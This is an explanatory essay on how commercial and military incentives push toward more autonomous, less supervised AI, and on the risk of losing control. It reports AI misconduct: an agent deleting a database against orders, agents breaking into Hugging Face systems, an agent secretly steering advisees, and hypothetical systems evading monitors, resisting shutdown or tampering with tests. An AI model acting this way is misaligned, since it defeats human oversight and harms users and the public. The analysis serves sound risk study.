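# Incentives to build powerful, controllable AI and the likelihood of losing control of it

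## What counts as losing control of an AI system?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has become more pressing now that companies sell AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Companies, armed forces and governments want powerful AI systems because these can help them earn money and win wars. They also want the systems to be controllable, because a system that does not follow its owner's instructions is of little use to the owner. Some people who study the subject expect owners to keep AI under control out of self-interest, while others expect competition to push owners into building and using systems that they cannot control.

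Part of the disagreement arises because "loss of control" has no settled meaning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that these words, taken literally, cover things that have already happened. For example, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code was meant to cover such cases.

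The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses a much stricter definition: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A deleted database falls well short of that. At the other extreme, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reach them, so people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). It makes more sense to treat loss of control as a matter of degree than to pick one of these thresholds.

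### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. An event's degree depends on its severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

The mildest degree is deviation, in which an AI system departs from what people intended but does limited damage and is easily stopped. The Operator purchase is an example, and Stix and colleagues would not call it loss of control. Bounded loss of control begins at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they adapted from one the US government uses for cyberattacks of national importance. In one such scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Staff eventually take the systems offline, but recovery takes a long time. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and human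 extinction is the standard example.

To build the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They classified eight as bounded and four as strict. The scale is less precise than its dollar figures suggest, because Stix and colleagues used the same price to measure both severity and persistence. The two measures therefore always rise together, which leaves no natural place for a modest but permanent loss.

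An event's place on the scale also doesn't show what might follow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people stopped them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping these agents does not assure that humans will keep control of more capable systems. Stix and colleagues add that control can be lost gradually, so it may be hard to tell exactly when it was lost, even afterwards.

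### Three routes, and how misuse differs

The possibility that gets the most attention is that an AI system resists correction. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include hiding its behaviour from monitors and evading attempts to shut it down. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual explanation of why a system would resist being switched off. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a system that plans well and has the wrong goal will tend to have reason to stay on and gather power, even without a survival instinct or malice.

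Most of the evidence for this route comes from artificial tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Uuk and colleagues also note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because doing so would itself be dangerous.

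The second route is gradual delegation, which means letting AI systems make decisions that people used to make or check. This can happen without any system disobeying. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system choose routes, then set prices, then negotiate contracts. Each step saves money. After some years, nobody on the staff can judge whether a contract is sound, and the company's rivals have made the same change, so the company would go out of business if it went back. Some of this mechanism is already visible on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI help had fallen by 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. That is still a long way from a society that cannot reverse course. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes this slow loss of control, through drift and dependency, alongside the older picture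 of a single threshold at which a capable system either stays under control or does not.

Self-interest is a weaker safeguard when control is lost through delegation. An owner has an obvious reason to repair a system that disobeys, but much less reason to change one that does what the owner asked when the harm comes from many other owners delegating too.

The third route is an accident with systems too fast to supervise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a scenario in which several AI systems automatically compete for energy, or for cash in financial markets, and drain the supply before anyone can intervene. This could happen even if none of the systems had a wrong goal. Stix and colleagues call such a failure a "pure malfunction", and they expect these failures to continue even if researchers learn to give AI exactly the goals they intend. *AI Loss of Control Incident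 Management* recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidents, and escalating countermeasures for a system that works against its operators. It also classes over-dependence on AI as an accident, which seems a poor fit because a circuit breaker does little for people who no longer know how to manage without AI.

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which the AI obeys a person who wants to do harm. A criminal who uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails still controls it. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use as a separate category of risk. The distinction matters in practice because making a system more obedient reduces the danger that it will resist human control but doesn't prevent misuse, and may even make misuse easier. Misuse can become loss of control, for example if someone instructs an AI system to escape all human oversight and then can't call it back.

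### How training can produce the wrong goal

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users didn't intend. Misalignment is different from incompetence. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company and may be very good at it.

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system does something, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Repeating this many times strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, which may not be the behaviour the developers wanted. In Carlsmith's example, developers wanted a system to complete the race in a boat-racing game, and they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles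 and hit the same blocks over and over.

A better reward would have fixed the boat's behavior, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, going to that spot had earned the same score as getting the coin, so nobody could have told by watching which goal the agent had learned.

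Uuk and colleagues explain that an AI system that reliably pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but that strong enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control. A developer can therefore work on the system's goals, the safeguards, or both, all of which takes time and money.

### Where incentives enter the argument

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the worry about systems that resist correction into six premises. Each assumes that the ones before it are true:

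1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks which bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
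4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Incentives first matter at the second premise, in the decision to build. Carlsmith expects people to build planning systems mainly because they are useful. The decision to deploy, between the third and fourth premises, also depends on incentives and is more delicate. A company would not profit from a house-cleaning robot that kills its customers' cats, so blatant misbehaviour tends to keep a product off the market. The more worrying systems pass the tests, make money, and would seek power only in circumstances that the tests left out. A system that understood its own situation might even behave well during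 testing because deployment would bring it more influence. Whoever decides on its release must then weigh real profits against an uncertain risk, perhaps while a rival is about to release something similar.

The six premises cover only the first route. Someone who rejects the third premise, and thinks well-behaved AI will be easy to build, still has to consider losing control through delegation or fast accidents.

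### Externality, equilibrium and hazard

Three ideas help in judging what these incentives lead to.

An externality is a harm that someone's choice causes to others, so the chooser has no selfish reason to count it. Carlsmith uses carbon emissions as a comparison. Suppose a company would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing an AI system early, and that the early release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing the world $5 trillion. The company can lose no more than it owns, say $100 billion. On average, the added risk costs the world $5 billion but the company only $100 million, so the company profits from an early release that leaves the world worse off overall. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison with carbon is imperfect, because a bad enough AI accident could kill the people who caused it, which gives them a personal stake most polluters lack. But if each release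 adds only a little to the danger, the personal stake in each decision is small too.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switches to the left alone will crash. Some equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose two companies can each test a new system for a year or skip the tests. If both test, each earns 3. If both skip, each earns 2, because customers trust neither product. If only one skips, it captures the market and earns 4, while the other earns 1. Skipping pays better whatever the rival does, so both skip and earn 2, although both would prefer 3. This result depends on the payoffs. If skipping alone were so dangerous that a company earned 2.5 instead of 4, two companies that both tested would have no reason to stop.

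A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to about an 18 per cent chance of disaster over ten years and 64 per cent over fifty. The total depends as much on how long the hazard lasts as on its level, so a hazard of 1 per cent a year over twenty years also adds up to about 18 per cent.

Stix and colleagues use this kind of reasoning. They compare every deployment of a sufficiently capable and well-connected AI system to a roll of the dice, and conclude that most paths eventually lead to loss of control. That conclusion holds if the hazard stays above some fixed level, but it does not follow if people learn to reduce it fast enough. For example, a hazard that starts at 2 per cent a year and halves every year adds up to a total risk of just under 4 per cent, however long one waits.

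## Why do companies want AI that is more capable and less supervised?

Whether the hazard falls over time depends partly on what companies choose to build and how closely people watch it. A program that drafts a reply to a customer's complaint saves an employee a few minutes, but one that also checks the order, issues the refund and sends the reply saves the employer most of that employee's wage, so its developer can charge far more for it. To do the whole job, the program has to plan and keep working without asking someone at every step.

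### Why useful AI tends to plan

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan, and puts the most weight on how useful such systems would be. Planning here means choosing actions that lead to some result, based on a picture of how the world works. Selling a product and running an experiment both call for planning, especially when there is little room for trial and error. A system that does such work well also has to understand the people around it, and what more money or authority would let it do. The knowledge that makes it good at business strategy would also help it gain power over people.

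A planning system may also be the cheapest way to automate work that doesn't strictly need planning. Many useful tasks offer too little data to train a dedicated system, so a developer may do better to train one system with a broad understanding of the world that can learn new tasks quickly. Carlsmith compares this to a market in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. Manufacturers then have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables.

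Planning might even develop without anyone wanting it. A sophisticated enough system trained only to predict text might start planning internally because this improves its predictions, and its developers might be unable to tell.

Carlsmith, writing in 2021, also saw reasons to doubt that companies will need AI that plans. Some tasks, such as translating a text or classifying a protein, don't seem to require planning, and people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task needs. Self-driving cars, for example, have managed with little of the broad understanding that driving seems to require. A company could also split a planning job into pieces. To automate a chief executive's strategy work, one system might propose plans, another predict their effect on earnings, and a third judge whether they are legal. People could then do some of the pieces themselves, including the checking.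 But Carlsmith expects pressure to reduce the human role, because people would increasingly slow the whole system down as the rest of it got faster.

Developers have since made clear that they want agents that plan. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes the plans that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out for investors in October 2026. Anthropic wants to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once, a goal it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

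### What supervision costs

Supervising an AI agent takes a person's time and delays the work while the agent waits. In a hypothetical example, a software company pays an engineer $100 an hour, and a repair that takes the engineer five hours costs $500. An AI agent can do the same repair in half an hour with $20 of computing. Under close supervision, the agent stops four times to ask for approval. Each request waits half an hour before the engineer gets to it, and then takes 15 minutes to answer. When the repair is finished, the engineer spends an hour checking it. The company could instead keep only the final check, or drop all the checks.

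| Supervision (invented numbers) | Engineer's time | Cost per repair | Saving against $500 | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four approvals and a final check | 2 hours | $220 | $280 | 4.5 hours |
| Final check only | 1 hour | $120 | $380 | 1.5 hours |
| None | 0 | $20 | $480 | 0.5 hours |

The agent is well worth having even under close supervision, but dropping all supervision saves another $200 per repair and finishes the work nine times as fast. It also allows more repairs, since one engineer can closely supervise only four in an eight-hour day. The speed advantage grows as the AI gets faster. If the next version of the agent needs five minutes per repair instead of thirty, a closely supervised repair still takes over four hours, and an unsupervised one is 49 times as fast.

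The company also has to count the cost of mistakes. Suppose the checks cost $200 per repair and would catch an error that costs the company $3,000. They pay for themselves only if an unsupervised agent would make that error more than once in 15 repairs. Once the agent improves to one error in 100 repairs, skipping the checks saves $200 per repair and costs $30 on average. The risk of a rare disaster could make the checks worthwhile again. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50 million adds $500 to the expected cost of each repair. But a company that has done 10,000 repairs will probably never have seen the disaster, and may well leave it out of the calculation. Harm to other people is an externality, so the company has even less reason to count it.

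Some evidence suggests that real agents also spend much of their time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, quotes a finding by Anthropic that Claude sessions at the company are idle about 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the sessions could finish in a fifth of the time. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the idle time includes sessions that people leave open over lunch, and some of the human input improves the work.

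The company selling an AI agent also has a financial reason to want it to spend less time waiting for approval. According to Franzen, Anthropic earned 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage-based charges, and an agent that is waiting for approval uses almost nothing. Anthropic also has to pay for computing capacity for years ahead, whether or not it uses it, including about $125 billion over five years for one equipment lease.

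Supervision has value to customers, who may be liable for what an agent does. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. That uncertainty gives customers a reason to check agents more closely, but Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

### How much money is at stake

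Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It still made an operating loss of $693 million. In the third quarter, it took in $16.8 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

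Investors expect much larger revenues than these. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), which is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), beating the $75 billion record set in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The shares opened 34 per cent higher on the first day of trading, briefly valuing Anthropic at over $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Rivals are raising money on a similar scale. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

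In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors it saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A potential market is what sellers would earn if every possible customer bought, so the figure is a sales pitch rather than a forecast, but it does indicate what Anthropic hopes to sell. If the figure is annual, as these figures usually are, it is roughly a quarter of world output and far more than the world spends on software. A market that large makes sense only if AI does work that employers now pay people to do, and any time people spend checking the AI is labour it hasn't replaced.

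Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are not legally bound to maximise profit. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Observers disagree about how much this restrains it. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincerely worried about the technology, but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. That doesn't settle the question, since someone who thinks a careful company should stay in front would also want the money. Either way, Anthropic now has outside shareholders who expect it to grow.

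### Why AI research is the biggest prize

Most automation makes a company's existing work cheaper. Automating AI research could also make the company's next AI system better, which could then do better research. Anthropic has said that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Mowshowitz reads its filing as making this the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors have also put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to use AI to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", The Information reports.

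Anthropic's work has already sped up. By June 2026, its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Code volume is a poor measure of progress, because AI can easily write more code than a project needs. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more useful estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the company's internal use of AI had probably contributed.

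The pressure to remove people from research grows as AI takes over more of it. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. In an invented example, a project needs 100 days of human work, and AI can do its share almost instantly. If people still do 50 days of the work, the project runs twice as fast. At 20 days it runs five times as fast, at ten days ten times, and at one day a hundred times. Each day of human work that the company removes increases the speed by more than the last, so the company gives up the most speed by keeping the final human checks.

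The same law limits how far this can go, because research also depends on experiments, which need computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that if all the world's most brilliant people worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its current computing power, progress would probably be slower than it is today. Once computing power is the bottleneck, removing the last human check saves little time. If an experiment takes a week to run, an hour for someone to decide whether to run it adds little delay.

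### Handing research over to AI

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" for the process of AI companies passing their research to AI agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions.

AI agents have made the most progress in carrying out tasks. They write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic reports that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

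AI also does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI. This figure understates human supervision because engineers also see some of what their agents do during ordinary work, though engineers trying to finish a project aren't looking for sabotage.

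People still make the major decisions, such as which research to pursue and whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues regard handing these decisions to AI as the most dangerous step. A misaligned agent with that authority could train its successor to share its goals and tamper with the tests meant to detect the problem. The successor would be more capable and could do the same, which they call a "misalignment cycle". People could let this happen without ever deciding to give up control, just by trusting an agent that had passed its tests.

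Requiring people to approve important decisions may not be enough. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Better safeguards would also take time or money. Companies could set monitors to block suspicious actions more aggressively, but this would probably slow the agents down. They could also employ more reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 a week would need almost two years to read them all, although it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

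Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect Handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. This claim is stronger than some of the companies' own predictions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at just over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's prediction is also about what AI will be able to do, while Pistillo and colleagues count Handoff as complete only when companies have also given AI the authority to make every decision. A company could stop short of that.

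### Could supervised tools earn nearly as much?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, without companies building autonomous general-purpose systems. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy, and that AI lacking at least one of these can remain a tool.

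The repair example supports part of this. Close supervision preserved $280 of the possible $480 saving, or 58 per cent, and a single final check preserved 79 per cent. Anthropic's revenue also supports it, since the company grew more than tenfold in a year while people were still directing and approving much of what its agents did. That growth is good evidence for the value of supervised AI but weaker evidence for narrow tools, because customers pay for Claude partly for the many kinds of work it can handle.

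But close supervision by every company may not last, because any one of them could save another $200 per repair by dropping the checks and use the money to undercut the others. Aguirre may well be right that tools would be enough for society, but companies would still have a reason to go further unless a common rule stopped them all. The tool approach is also weakest in AI research, where a human step that causes little delay at first can end up holding back nearly everything else, at least until computing power becomes the tighter limit.

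Slow adoption by ordinary businesses could weaken the motive too. Anthropic's sales depend heavily on a small group of customers. Its five largest customers brought in about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and Franzen reports that just over 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September. If most other businesses take years to reorganise their work around agents, developers will earn less from making agents more autonomous and will have more time to make them safe.

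There are two reasons not to rely on this. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and slow sales would make those bills harder to pay, which could push the company to sell more autonomy to its existing customers. AI developers can also automate their own research without waiting for other businesses to change how they work, because they write the software, own or rent the computers, and employ the people whose approval the agents need.

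## What do governments and armed forces expect to gain, and are they racing?

Governments share in the money companies make from AI, mostly through taxes, but they also want AI for security. Some officials believe the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, could dominate all the others. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry even if AI never earns a profit.

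### Would the first to build AGI dominate the rest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

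*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this argument before rejecting its conclusion. The argument is that many copies of an AGI working together would speed up science and economic growth, and a country far ahead in both could build better weapons. Its lead might also widen quickly if AI sped up AI research itself. If a country is six months ahead when AI makes its research ten times as fast, it will have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time its rival reaches that point.

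The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from the research organisation RAND, that better technology may not let a state dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it, because it can destroy cities without first defeating an army. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

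AGI would change this only if it allowed a country to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in an operation it could never rehearse. If that took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all worked would be only 37 per cent. A perfect defence would be harder still, because the other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about US missile defences.

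Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. He also accepts that countermeasures could themselves be dangerous, and sets aside the possibility that AI could control people's minds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a fair objection to confident claims about what superintelligence can't do, but it applies equally to confident claims that superintelligence would bring victory to whoever built it.

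A lead would also have to be large and last long enough to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country using today's AI, but not over a country only one step behind. Rivals can stay close by training their own systems on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state hackers, AI companies were at about level two or three in mid-2025. A rival that saw itself falling behind might also resort to sabotage.

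An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might give one country a large lead before spies or saboteurs could close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading systems, leaving no country with the advantage. They don't regard their case as conclusive, since AI might also improve companies' defences against theft. Even so, a lasting lead over a nuclear-armed rival requires several uncertain conditions to hold at once, which makes the prospect of world domination a poor basis for policy. It is much more plausible that smaller leads have military value. For example, Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

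### Why armed forces delegate decisions

An armed force has the same reason to remove human checks as the software company that wants faster repairs, and an enemy can also exploit any delay. In a hypothetical example, 60 drones approach a ship over five minutes, and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each target. One officer can check 15, so the ship needs four officers. If the enemy sends 600 drones next time, it needs 40. The navy will probably let software fire unless someone objects, which nobody will have time to do.

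Intelligence work creates similar pressure. AI can search far more images and signals than human analysts can, and might be able to find nuclear submarines and missile launchers. During a crisis, commanders may have little time to question its results.

Fear of a rival makes both pressures stronger. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that slow purchasing and a strong preference for human control may delay military use of AI, but that the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states will become intolerable. Once one side's systems react in seconds, the other side's must too. Brundage warns that this could lead to a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other and do serious harm before anyone could step in,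 even though neither side wanted a war.

Armed forces also have reasons to be cautious. A weapon that attacks its own side is worse than useless. Brundage thinks neither the United States nor China wants the other to entirely lose control of its AI. Fearon adds that the risk of hacking could make commanders less willing to start a complex operation, because they can't be sure their own systems will work.

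The US defence department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, as AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) reports, and OpenAI made its own deal in early 2026. But these sums are a poor guide to how much the department delegates to AI, because software that summarises reports can cost as much as software that picks targets.

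Nuclear weapons are the one area where governments have explicitly promised to keep people in charge. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. Rendall and colleagues note that several nations have given such assurances, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want something similar today.

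A promise about the launch decision also doesn't cover much of what leads up to it. A president could make the final choice personally while relying on AI to detect incoming missiles, trace their origin and predict what the enemy will do next. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might give more rational advice than frightened people. But it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might trick it.

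### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest public evidence of what the US military wants from AI companies comes from a dispute over how it may use Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to let the defence department use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

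Months of negotiation failed, and in February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, while Trump banned its products across the government. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Anthropic sued in March. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

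The two laws led to two court cases, with opposite results so far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no sound basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling still lets the military choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

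On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

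The Pentagon and Anthropic both want AI they can rely on, but they disagree about who should decide what it does. The Pentagon considers a model out of control if it refuses an order or stops working in combat, while Anthropic worries about an unreliable model making lethal decisions. The Pentagon's position shows that it wants the option of using Claude in autonomous weapons, but not that it has delegated lethal decisions to Claude. The dispute also shows other developers that a company that sets limits on military use could lose far more than one contract, even if it later wins in court. OpenAI's quick agreement added to that pressure by showing that the Pentagon had another supplier, whatever limits OpenAI obtained for itself.

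### Are the United States and China racing to AGI?

Two countries can compete hard in AI without racing to AGI. They might be competing to have the best factory robots, the most customers or the deadliest drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else.

Some US statements fit that description well. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and promised there to remove regulatory barriers and speed up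 data centre construction. In 2026, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

US policy has been less single-minded than these statements suggest. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. The administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which makes much more sense if the goal is to win customers than if it is to reach AGI first. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the country could be racing through its companies even if its government has no consistent plan.

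The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI is weaker. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does include exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI and sounds less dramatic than the English one. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious national AGI project would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

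China may still be racing. Its government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. If so, Chinese developers might spend far more once they could get the chips. A secret programme would also not appear in published plans.

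A project of this size would be difficult, though possible, to hide. Brundage notes that advanced AI needs large, visible data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain, although outsiders can't easily tell who is using the chips or for what. Rendall and colleagues therefore seem right to conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Their judgement covers only what China says and does in public, however, and a government that treats AI like electricity today could change its mind after one alarming breakthrough.

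American policy could itself bring about that change. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States restricts Chinese AI more aggressively and China looks for ways to apply pressure in return, possibly over Taiwan. Each government can then cite the other's reaction as proof that it was right to worry.

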